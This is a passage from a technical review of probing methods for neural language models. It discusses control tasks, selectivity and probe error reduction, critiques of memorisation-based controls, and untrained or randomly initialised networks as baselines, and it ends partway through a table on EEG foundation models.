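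Hewitt and Liang compared selectivity on the two layers. They also included a bidirectional LSTM with random, untrained weights on top of ELMo's trained input layer.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

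The linear probe's control-task accuracy, which is its tagging accuracy minus its selectivity, is 75.7 percent on the untrained network, 71.2 percent on the first layer and 65.2 percent on the second. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. The first layer's slightly higher tagging accuracy may therefore come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

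Hewitt and Liang apply the same reasoning to the untrained network. An MLP probe scores 97.1 percent on the untrained network and 97.0 percent on ELMo's second layer. Because the probe on the second layer has less access to word identity, they conclude that it must reach its accuracy by using properties that emerged in ELMo's training. On this reasoning, the similar scores don't show that the second layer holds nothing useful that ELMo learned about parts of speech.

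This reading assumes that the probe relies on word identity for real tags roughly as much as it can for random labels. That may be false, because tagging a word requires much less than identifying it exactly. If the second layer gives "walk" and "run" nearly the same vector, a probe would struggle to give them different random labels but would have no trouble tagging both as verbs. Control accuracy would then fall even though the probe could still access the information it needs for tagging.

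Hewitt and Liang say the second layer's advantage in selectivity is consistent across all probes, but their table has an exception. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, because its real-task accuracy falls from 89.7 to 84.5 percent. For tagging, the selectivity gap is more robust than the accuracy gap. Voita and Titov found the selectivity gap at every probe size, while which layer had the higher accuracy changed with the seed. In his companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

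Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) returned to that question in *Conditional probing*. They gave one probe the word's input-layer vector together with the vector from the layer under study, then subtracted the performance of a second probe that received only the input-layer vector. Since both probes can identify the word, a layer gets no credit for making word identity easy to read. They measured performance as the number of bits by which a representation reduces a linear probe's uncertainty about the tag.

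When they simply compared each layer with the input layer, the first layer led the second by 0.20 to 0.16 bits on fine-grained tags. When both probes could also use the input layer, its lead shrank to 0.01 bits (0.21 against 0.20). Much of the original gap therefore came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. But the first layer stayed slightly ahead, so the second layer's higher selectivity did not mean it held more usable information about parts of speech. For the labels on dependency edges, the first layer kept most of its lead, with 1.00 bits against 0.87.

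### Differences and ratios

Selectivity is a difference, and a difference can give a misleading ranking when accuracies are close to 100 percent. An alternative is probe error reduction, or PER, which Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, define as

PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

A PER of 1 means the probe makes no errors on the real task, and a PER of 0 means it does no better than on the control. Liétard and colleagues kept selectivity for classification but used PER for regression, where the probe predicts a number instead of a class. For example, they predicted the coordinates of cities from the vectors for the cities' names and measured the error in kilometres. An MLP on the larger version of BERT had a PER of 0.585, so its average error was 41.5 percent of the control error. Their control permutes the targets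 across places, so it amounts to label shuffling and does not test for memorised word types.

The same formula works with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where the errors are 100 minus the accuracies:

| Probe | Real-task error | Control error | Selectivity | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, one-layer MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Dependencies, bilinear, ELMo layer 1 | 11.0 | 17.6 | 6.6 | 0.38 |
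| Tagging, linear, ELMo layer 1 | 2.8 | 28.8 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Tagging, linear, ELMo layer 2 | 3.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 0.90 |

The bilinear dependency probe has higher selectivity than the tagging MLP but a much lower PER. PER is selectivity divided by the control error, which is the maximum possible selectivity. The tagging MLP's control error is 7.2 points, so its selectivity of 4.5 points is more than half the maximum. The bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.6 points out of a possible 17.6.

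The choice of measure also affects the layer comparison. With a linear probe, the second layer's 5.4-point advantage disappears under PER because the real-task and control errors both grow by about a fifth from the first layer to the second. With an MLP, the second layer still leads under PER, 0.75 to 0.63.

PER has its own weakness near the ceiling, where the control error is so small that a slight change in it moves the ratio a lot. If the tagging MLP had scored one percentage point higher on the control task, its PER would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.56. Some of the control error is also unavoidable, because some words never occur in the training set.

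The two measures always agree on whether a probe beats its control, which is all some studies need to check. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used selectivity to screen MLP probes on language models, including probes for a task about the colours of objects. For all six models, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82 percent of the time. But the control probes did as well or better for every model, so the study rejected all six results. For one Llama model, the control probe scored 88.2 percent and the real probe 82.4 percent. The task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe could do well by listing common colours.

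PER also treats an error of zero as attainable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces perfection with an estimate of the best score that the full input allows:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor here is the score achievable from simple inputs chosen in advance, not a score on random labels. Garg tested the measure on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On data unlike the transformers' training data, a probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the available range rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The drop in R² therefore does not by itself show that the representation had got worse.

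## When selectivity misleads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the usual interpretation of selectivity, which is that a high score indicates that the representation encodes the property, while a low score leaves open whether the probe exploited something else. Either part of this interpretation can be wrong, because selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the encoder's vectors and on how closely the real label depends on the word.

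### Easy access to word identity

A probe can have low selectivity because the encoder makes words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. If each vector also included one number per word type in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all the others, a linear probe could attach any label to any word with a single weight, and its control-task accuracy would rise to the ceiling. Its tagging accuracy should stay at about 96.6 percent, so its selectivity would fall to roughly zero, even though the extended vectors would still contain everything ELMo represented about parts of speech, in the same form.

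Real encoders also differ in how easily a probe can learn random labels from them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained the same kind of MLP on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The MLP learned 69.58 percent of the random labels from the trained network and 45.71 percent from the copy. Training had the opposite effect in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, where an MLP learned 95.5 percent of the random labels from an untrained LSTM and 88.2 percent from ELMo's second layer. The input vectors may explain the difference, since the untrained LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors, while the copy of GPT-2 had random weights throughout.

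Hewitt and Liang can accept this, since they compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. With the extended ELMo vectors, low selectivity correctly indicates that the probe could have tagged most words from memory. It does not show that the probe has too much capacity or that ELMo represents parts of speech badly. To learn about the probe, a researcher has to keep the encoder fixed and vary the probe, as Hewitt and Liang did in their main comparison.

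High selectivity does not show that the encoder learned the property. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained LSTM, whose own weights were random. Spelling could contribute to such a score. ELMo's input layer builds word vectors from characters, so a probe may learn from its labels that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. This rule helps with real tags but not with random ones, so it raises selectivity even though the probe, rather than the encoder, learned the rule.

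### Negative selectivity

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 tasks on two open language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They probed 19 checkpoints of each model, from the first training step to step 143,000. Two of the tasks concern a word's place in the grammatical tree of its sentence. Dependency length is the direction and distance from a word to its parent, and dependency depth is the number of steps from the word up to the root. On both tasks, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models, though it rose steadily during training.

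The explanation is the same as for the negative score on ELMo's input layer. As Wang and colleagues point out, the control label depends only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read, while length and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. For example, "play" has depth 0 in "the children play", where it is the root, but depth 1 in "the play ended".

A little algebra shows how a negative score can rise. Let *W* be the accuracy on the real task of the best predictor that sees only the word. Then

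selectivity = (real accuracy − *W*) − (control accuracy − *W*)

The first bracket is the probe's advantage over word identity. The second is how much easier it is to predict random labels from the word than real ones. Suppose *W* is 35 percent and control accuracy is 85 percent throughout training, while real accuracy climbs from 45 to 60 percent. The probe's advantage over word identity grows from 10 to 25 points, but selectivity stays negative, rising from −40 to −25.

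Control scores changed very little over training in the Pythia models, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was nearly a copy of the real-accuracy curve, shifted vertically. This mattered little for the study, which tested whether the training signal concentrates on a property before probes can decode it. Wang and colleagues dated the second event by the steepest rise in selectivity, and a constant shift does not move that point. When they used raw scores instead, the order of the two events changed for only one of the 12 tasks in each model. They still advise caution about tasks whose selectivity is negative overall.

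Hewitt and Liang had already found negative selectivity in 2019. On the untrained LSTM, their MLP probe predicted 86.5 percent of dependency edges correctly but had a selectivity of −9.0. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the probe found nothing.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* rightly rejects its probes for the colours of objects, which did no better than their controls. But it also treats the match between real and control scores as support for a stronger conclusion, that none of its decoders could recover anything about the colour that depends on the input. A comparison with random labels cannot establish this. The Pythia probes, for example, scored below their controls even as they recovered more about the sentence's structure during training.

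### Control scores below zero

Five of Wang and colleagues' tasks have a different problem. In these tasks, the probe predicts a number for an n-gram (a run of one, two or three tokens), such as the log probability of a token given the one before it. No n-gram in the test set occurs in the training set, and the control gives each n-gram a random number drawn from the real distribution. A control probe therefore cannot learn which numbers the test n-grams were given.

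Its accuracy on a classification task would be at chance. Here the score is R², which compares the probe's squared error with that of always predicting the mean, and R² has no lower limit. Suppose the random targets have variance σ² around their mean. The probe has fitted noise in its training set, so its predictions scatter around the same mean with variance τ², unrelated to the targets. The two variances add up in the squared error:

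R² = 1 − (σ² + τ²)/σ² = −τ²/σ²

If the predictions scatter half as widely as the targets, R² is −0.25. Wang and colleagues found a negative control R² throughout training on all five tasks. Subtracting a negative control score raises selectivity above the probe's own score, and on some tasks selectivity exceeded 1, the R² of a perfect probe. For example, the best probe for a single token's log-probability in Pythia-1B had an R² of 0.886 at the end of training, so a control score of −0.25 would give a selectivity of 1.136.

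In this case, a probe that fits the random training targets more closely makes more extreme predictions for new n-grams, so its control score falls and its selectivity rises when it should fall. Counting negative control scores as zero would avoid this, since a probe can always get close to zero by predicting the mean.

### A prompt used as a probe

Li, Cotterell and Sachan wanted a probing method that learns as little as possible by itself. They gave GPT-2 a prompt with the sentence, a separator, the word to tag and an end marker, and took its prediction of the next symbol as the tag, instead of training a classifier on its vectors. They kept GPT-2's weights and the random vectors for the new tag symbols fixed, and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the prompt.

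They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe, on GPT-2 and on the copy with random weights:

| Method | GPT-2: real / control | GPT-2: selectivity | Random weights: real / control | Random weights: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 / 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear | 89.56 / 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 | 3.08 |

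On random weights, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58 percent. It exactly matched this baseline on named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns much less on its own than the two classifiers do. But in the control task on the trained network, prompting learned more of the random labels than either classifier and had the lowest selectivity.

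Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by arguing that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. If it depended on the probe alone, they argue, a probe should be able to learn the random labels from any representation, yet all three methods did much worse when the model's weights were random. They therefore still consider prompting more selective.

This explains how both results can be true, but it doesn't rule out memorization by the prompting method. GPT-2 had never seen the random labels and its weights were fixed, so the prefix must have stored enough of them to get three quarters of the words right. The prefix needed the trained network to do this, but it also used the trained network when it scored 94.28 percent on real tags. Memorization could therefore explain much of that score. The test on random weights shows only what the prefix can do without a trained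 network.

Li and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference that supports this reading. A trained prefix may act like an adapter, a small module inserted between a network's layers to steer it towards a new task. The prefix can steer existing computations in a trained network, but noise interferes with it in a random one. If so, the prefix can learn more in a trained network, and tests with random weights underestimate how much it can learn there.

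Selectivity does not rank the three methods fairly either, because their inputs differ. The linear probe reads only GPT-2's last layer, the MLP reads a learned mixture of all 12, and the prompt repeats the word just before the model names its tag. Word identity may be easier to use in some of these inputs than in others, so the linear probe's selectivity of 40.81 may not come from its simplicity alone. Label frequencies also differ between the tasks. The most common label makes up 12.58 percent of the labels in the real task and 6.58 percent in the control. Always guessing the most common label in each task would therefore give a selectivity of 6.00, which is enough to explain the 5.48 for prompting on random weights.

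### Ambiguity, lookup tables and memorisation

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines but object to the design of control tasks. They first point out that giving each word type one label removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. They argue that fixed labels and random assignment together may produce a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language.

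The control task is trivial in that a lookup table solves it without any training, and the table's accuracy equals the task's ceiling. If 3 percent of the test tokens belong to word types that never occur in the training data, and the most frequent label covers 13 percent, the table scores 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.13, or 97.4 percent. If 10 percent of the test tokens belong to such word types, it scores 91.3 percent.

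Hewitt and Liang can reply that they want the task to be solvable only by memory. They say that selectivity puts a probe's accuracy "in context with the probe's capacity to memorize from word types". The control task measures how close a probe can get to the lookup table from a vector alone, and on ELMo's first layer it clearly separates the linear probe from the MLP. But the loss of ambiguity also makes the control easier than the real task by an unknown amount, so a selectivity of zero has no particular meaning.

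Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising. Knowing a language involves a great deal of memory, most obviously for learning words, and choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang want to measure what the encoder has learned, and a probe that memorises its training labels adds knowledge that the encoder may lack. A probe with little capacity to memorise can still find what the encoder has memorised. German speakers learn the gender of most nouns word by word, and a German language model must do something similar to predict the right article. If the model's vectors place nouns of the same gender on the same side of a plane, a linear probe can find the gender with very few weights, and it would still do badly on random labels. But if the model stores gender separately for each noun, with no shared direction,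 a highly selective probe will miss it, and the objection that selectivity hides memorised knowledge holds.

Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's examples. Hewitt and Liang suspected that an MLP made mistakes on names such as "Environmental Systems Co." because it could combine features. Pimentel and colleagues argue that such mistakes call for a better probe, since the more complex probes were more accurate overall. The tagging results hardly settle this, because the MLP and the linear probe differed by only 0.1 points. The MLP led by 3.3 points on dependency edges, but Hewitt and Liang themselves accept an MLP for that task.

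The remaining disagreement is about how to choose a probe. Pimentel and colleagues would always take the most accurate one, because they define probing as estimating mutual information. Hewitt and Liang propose selectivity as a complement to accuracy, for "building intuition" about probes and models. But they also say a good probe is selective, and they chose some of their settings by hand to raise selectivity, so the charge that they reward poor memory is fair to that extent.

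### Test words that never occur in training

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks in their letter-counting study because no test word appears in training. They add that test words made of several tokens are new combinations of those tokens, that token IDs do not reveal spelling, and that a linear probe with no bias term has little capacity to memorise. Their probes were more than 80 percent accurate at most layers.

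They are right that the original control task is useless here, since every probe would score at chance on it. But they overstate Hewitt and Liang's position when they write that the two acknowledged such splits as a valid remedy. Hewitt and Liang mention only that earlier work used "careful task design", and say nothing about keeping test words out of training.

The conclusion that memorisation is impossible is too strong, because new words can end in fragments that occurred in training. If "-ness" occurred in training, a probe can learn from the labels that words ending in it contain at least two occurrences of "s", without any information about how the fragment is spelled. The probes on single fragments, which avoid this overlap, were more than 90 percent accurate in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. For whole words, a control task that assigned one random count to each final fragment could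 help test for this kind of memorisation.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much memorization can still help under such a split. They trained a probe to predict, from the beginning of a sentence, whether the coming verb is singular or plural. No sentence beginning occurred in both the training and the test set. Even so, a lookup table that used only the last token before the verb was 84.7 percent accurate, compared with 66.9 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The probe reached 93 percent, so the last token alone could account for about two thirds of its lead over guessing. Wang and colleagues tied their control labels to that token, which does recur across the two sets.

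Their n-gram tasks have a similar gap. The log-probability of a token given the two before it equals its log-probability given only the previous token plus a term for what the earlier token adds. In Pythia-1B, the best probe had an R² of 0.764 for the sum and only 0.179 for the added term. The three-token sequences in the test set were all new, but every token in them had occurred in training, and most of what the probe predicted did not require the full sequence.

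Testing on unseen words also doesn't show how much of the computation the probe does itself. If a model's vectors recorded the letter at each position of a word as separate features, a linear probe could count the p's by adding up the features for "p". It would succeed on new words even though the model stored only their spelling. An ordinary control task would not reveal this, because it measures only memory for word types.

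### When selectivity is informative

The control labels have to follow the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang do with words. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. A probe that beats this second control can tell successful from unsuccessful states at the same position.

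The same shuffle would work for parts of speech. Shuffling the tags among occurrences of "play" would preserve the word's real mixture of noun and verb labels, which would address the objection about ambiguity. The best strategy on this control is to give each word its most frequent tag, so the gap between real and control accuracy would reflect what the probe extracts beyond word identity.

With Hewitt and Liang's random labels, selectivity is most useful when word identity predicts the real label well. On a task such as dependency depth, memorising words would not produce high accuracy, and the probe's advantage over a word-only predictor is easier to interpret. Control accuracy also has to vary between the probes being compared. It does not vary when every test word is new, or when every probe reaches ceiling accuracy, as on the extended ELMo vectors.

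Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first layer meets these conditions, so Hewitt and Liang's comparison does show that the MLP can memorise far more of the vocabulary than the linear probe.

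## Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the encoder under study but random weights. Researchers train the same kind of probe on both and compare the scores. The probe on the untrained encoder can draw only on the input, the architecture and the probe's training labels, but these are often enough for a high score. In one early experiment, a probe on an untrained LSTM tagged 93.8 percent of words correctly, compared with about 97 percent for the best of the trained encoders.

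### Why random weights work

A network usually begins by multiplying each word's vector by a matrix. If the matrix is random, the distances between the vectors often change little. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of *n* points into on the order of (log *n*)/ε² dimensions will, with high probability, keep every squared distance between two points within a factor of 1 ± ε. Words with similar vectors therefore still have similar vectors, and a probe can still tell different words apart.

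Random projection can even help a linear probe. Thomas Cover argued in 1965 that points are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a space with more dimensions. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested this on sentence vectors built from pretrained word vectors of 300 numbers. When they multiplied each word vector by a random matrix with 4,096 rows, a linear classifier's accuracy at sorting questions by type rose from 81.5 to 88.8 percent. The matrix gave the classifier many more features without adding any information about the questions.

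Random layers also mix in the neighbouring words. Without its gates and nonlinear functions, a recurrent network such as an LSTM computes a state *h*ₜ from the current word's vector *e*ₜ and the previous state:

*h*ₜ = *We*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ = *We*ₜ + *UWe*ₜ₋₁ + *U*²*We*ₜ₋₂ + …

The state contains a trace of each earlier word, multiplied by a different matrix at each distance, so a probe can tell the previous word from the one before it. If *U* shrinks vectors, the traces of distant words fade. In a transformer, each attention layer adds a weighted average of vectors from other positions to the word's own vector. With small random weights, this is close to an unweighted average of the context.

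In "the children play", an untrained network's state for "play" contains a trace of "children", and in "the play ended" it contains a trace of "the". With enough labeled examples, a probe can learn that "play" combined with "children" is a verb and "play" combined with "the" is a noun.

Engineers have long used fixed random networks in reservoir computing, where they feed a signal into the network, called the reservoir, and train only a simple readout on its states. Wieting and Kiela trace fixed random layers back to perceptrons of the early 1960s. A probe on an untrained LSTM is a readout on a reservoir, and reservoir systems can solve real tasks, including speech recognition.

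### Fewer labels, larger gaps

The most informative early study of this baseline is Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs of the same design on translation, language modelling, predicting neighbouring sentences (skip-thought) and reproducing the input. They compared these with LSTMs whose weights, including the word vectors, were all random. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units.

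The probes predicted the usual 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 "supertags", labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. For example, the supertag of a transitive verb specifies a noun phrase on each side. Zhang and Bowman then repeated both experiments with 10 percent and 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The table gives the accuracy of each encoder's best LSTM layer and of a baseline that assigns each word its most frequent label.

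| | Tags: all labels | 10% | 1% | Supertags: all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

With all the training labels, the untrained LSTM was only 3 points less accurate than the language model at predicting tags, and it beat every encoder trained to reproduce its input. With 1 percent of the labels, its accuracy fell 19 points, to below that of the lookup table, while the language model's fell only 2.

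Zhang and Bowman propose that the probe on the untrained LSTM memorises configurations of words and their tags. This takes a lot of data, because training on "the play" teaches a probe little about "a dog" if the word vectors are unrelated. If an encoder has already grouped nouns together and determiners together, the probe needs only a few examples of each. The scores for the untrained LSTM's input layer fit this explanation. With 1 percent of the labels, a probe on the random word vectors alone scored about 79 percent, several points higher than a probe on the LSTM above them. The traces of neighbouring words in the LSTM's output seem to have acted mostly as noise when the probe had too few examples to learn how to use them.

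To test the explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to take an LSTM's state at one position and identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing among about 1,000 words of moderate frequency. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

This result makes the language model's lead in tagging more convincing. If probes tagged words only by recognising them and their neighbours, the untrained LSTM should have had the highest tagging accuracy, since it gives the best access to the neighbours. The language model gives worse access but better tagging accuracy, so its states must contain something else that helps the probe. The steep loss of accuracy with fewer labels suggests that the probe on the untrained LSTM tags words by memorising configurations, though the test does not show this directly.

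At least some of the difference in tagging accuracy between layers comes from the architecture rather than from training. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation encoders was better for tagging than the second, which on its own suggests that training stores parts of speech low in the network. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs, with 93.8 percent accuracy on the first layer and 90.5 percent on the second. A trained encoder's accuracy at each layer therefore needs to be compared with that of an untrained encoder.

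### Sentence encoders and ELMo

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, had already used untrained encoders to represent whole sentences as vectors. One was an LSTM with random weights that read pretrained word vectors and kept the highest value in each dimension across the sentence. On several of their ten tasks, it came close to encoders trained on translation. Probes on its vectors identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8 percent accuracy, compared with 58.3 percent for an encoder trained to translate English into French.

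For one task, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences, and the probe had to detect the change. The untrained encoder scored 73.3 percent, the same as the translation encoders, although an average of the word vectors scored only 54.2. This was puzzling because the replaced word could be anywhere in the sentence, so information about position should not have helped. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture has other built-in biases that suit the task. But Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7 percent on the same task, which is chance. Wieting and Kiela used different word vectors, and they warn that details such as padding and pooling can favour some methods, so the cause of the earlier success is unclear.

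Wieting and Kiela mainly compared encoders on ten practical tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled pairs of sentences, beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. The older SkipThought encoder scored 0.4 points below the best random one, though it also used older word vectors. Training helped more on probing tasks that depend on word order. When a probe had to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, SkipThought scored 69.4 percent and the best random encoder scored 62.9 percent.

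They also recommend giving the random encoder as many dimensions as the trained one. Otherwise the comparison is partly between two probes of different sizes.

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) applied the baseline to ELMo. They kept its trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. Averaged across their tasks, the full ELMo scored 9.1 points higher than its input layer alone on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The random version also improved on the input layer, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of the full model's gain.

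The random ELMo did best when the relevant words were close together. In one task, the probe had to name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent. Its score on the random ELMo fell quickly as the two words got farther apart, but on the trained ELMo it was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. A random recurrent network that gradually loses information about each word as it processes others would produce this difference, which is good evidence that training taught ELMo to carry information across a sentence.

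Voita and Titov later used the same random ELMo to argue for a measure other than accuracy. They computed how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The number is lower when a probe can learn quickly from the representations. This measure separated the trained ELMo from the random one much more clearly than accuracy did.

### What to randomize

"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version of the baseline answers a different question.

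| Random part | What stays the same | What a higher score for the trained encoder suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and division of text into tokens | Training helped somewhere in the network |
| All layers above the word vectors | Trained word vectors, architecture | The trained layers add more than random mixing does |
| Word vectors, with no layers above them | Only the identity of each word | The probe uses more than memory for single words |
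| Order of the weights within each layer | The set of weight values in each layer | The arrangement of the weights matters, as well as their size |

Zhang and Bowman randomized everything, while Conneau, Tenney, and Hewitt and Liang all kept trained word vectors. Those vectors carry information from a lot of text, so a random network that uses them is a harder baseline to beat. If a trained encoder only matches this baseline, its layers may have added nothing, but the word vectors may still encode the property. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes random networks with random word vectors and with trained ones, so the effects of the word vectors and the layers can be separated.

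Untrained baselines that keep the trained word vectors can still differ in how their other weights are set. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses untrained transformers that keep the trained word vectors and final normalization step. One set of runs fixes the scaling factors inside the layers at 1, and another draws them at random. The study also varies σ, the standard deviation of the random weights, which is usually 0.02 by default. When σ is very small, the layers hardly change the vectors that pass through them, so a probe reads little more than the word vectors until σ is large enough for the layers to mix in more of the context.

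A researcher can also train the word vectors on the probing task while the layers above stay random. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions about who did what to whom. Its main method freezes the pretrained layers and trains the word vectors and a small output layer. The baseline trains the same parts but uses random frozen layers, so the two conditions differ only in where the frozen weights come from.

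*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found that transformers with random layers can learn a range of tasks when only their input and output embeddings are trained. Some produced text that was grammatical but mostly nonsensical. Such networks are therefore a demanding baseline for a pretrained model.

The simplest version uses no network. *Probing Across Time* (2021) gives each word type one random vector and trains a linear classifier on these vectors. The classifier can only memorise a label for each word. Zhang and Bowman's random word vectors behaved this way. A probe trained on them with all the labels scored about 90.2 percent on tags, almost the same as the lookup table's 89.9.

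A fresh random network usually differs from a trained one in both the sizes and the arrangement of its weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps every value and destroys only the arrangement. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) did this to image networks after a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. With further training, the shuffled networks did no better than networks that started from the original random weights.

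In transformers, the sizes of the weights sometimes matter even without their original arrangement. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) shuffled the weights of pretrained transformers before fine-tuning them. This removed much of the benefit of pretraining for addition and for finding an item in a long sequence, but less of it for sorting and language modelling. In the later *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), shuffling largely eliminated the benefit. All three studies trained the networks after shuffling and did not use probes, so they do not show how much the weight sizes contribute to probe accuracy. A probing study could measure this by adding a shuffled copy of the trained encoder to its baselines.

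### A test with 100 random networks

A single random network gives only one baseline score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained encoder with a set of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings on random networks.

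For probing, the test works as follows. The researcher trains a probe on the real encoder, then draws new random weights *B* times and trains a new probe on each random network. If *k* of the random networks score at least as high as the real encoder, the p-value has the same form as in the test with permuted labels:

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

If the real encoder were another draw from the same set, its score would be equally likely to have any rank, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 percent of the time.

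That guarantee holds for any *B*, but *B* again limits how small the p-value can get. A researcher who tests each of a model's 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation. In the first, linear probes used BERT's vectors, averaged over each film review, to predict whether the review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on the random networks. The later layers came closer to a significant difference.

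A random network can do well here because the average of its vectors still reflects which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" often reveal the review's sentiment. The tie is still surprising because the experiment used only 1,000 texts, and Zhang and Bowman had found that untrained encoders do badly when labeled examples are scarce. However, sentiment has only two classes, and a probe may need few examples to learn which words signal each one.

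The second experiment trained part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences. The trained BERT's accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. The trained BERT's advantage over the random networks was much smaller than its advantage over the majority-class baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is linearly available in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. A trained layer that scores no higher than the random networks may therefore carry the same information. The test measures what the trained model adds to the baseline, and a nonsignificant result means only that the experiment did not detect that the model added anything.

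The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above were random. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they already held a good deal of geographic information before the layers added any context. In the random networks, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. It stayed higher in the trained model, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' score.

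That number is the difference in R² divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, so it can be large even when the difference is modest. All 100 networks shared the same word vectors, so their scores may have varied very little. The trained layers do contribute to the R², but the word vectors already account for most of it.

The paper also lists alternatives that need less compute than a full set of random networks, such as randomizing a single block of layers, using partly trained checkpoints, or randomly rotating the vectors at the layer under study. Random rotation is of little use for linear probes, because a linear probe can undo it by rotating its own weights, so its accuracy should hardly change. Rotation is better suited to testing claims about individual neurons, because it spreads each neuron's activity over all the others.

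### Brain recordings

Some of the most extensive recent evidence comes from models of brain activity. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) examined six networks pretrained on EEG (recordings of electrical activity from the scalp), five of them public and one their own. They trained linear probes at several stages of each network, chose the best stage using validation data, and did the same for a randomly initialized copy of each network.

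| Task | Models for which random weights matched or beat pretraining |
|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 3 of 6 |
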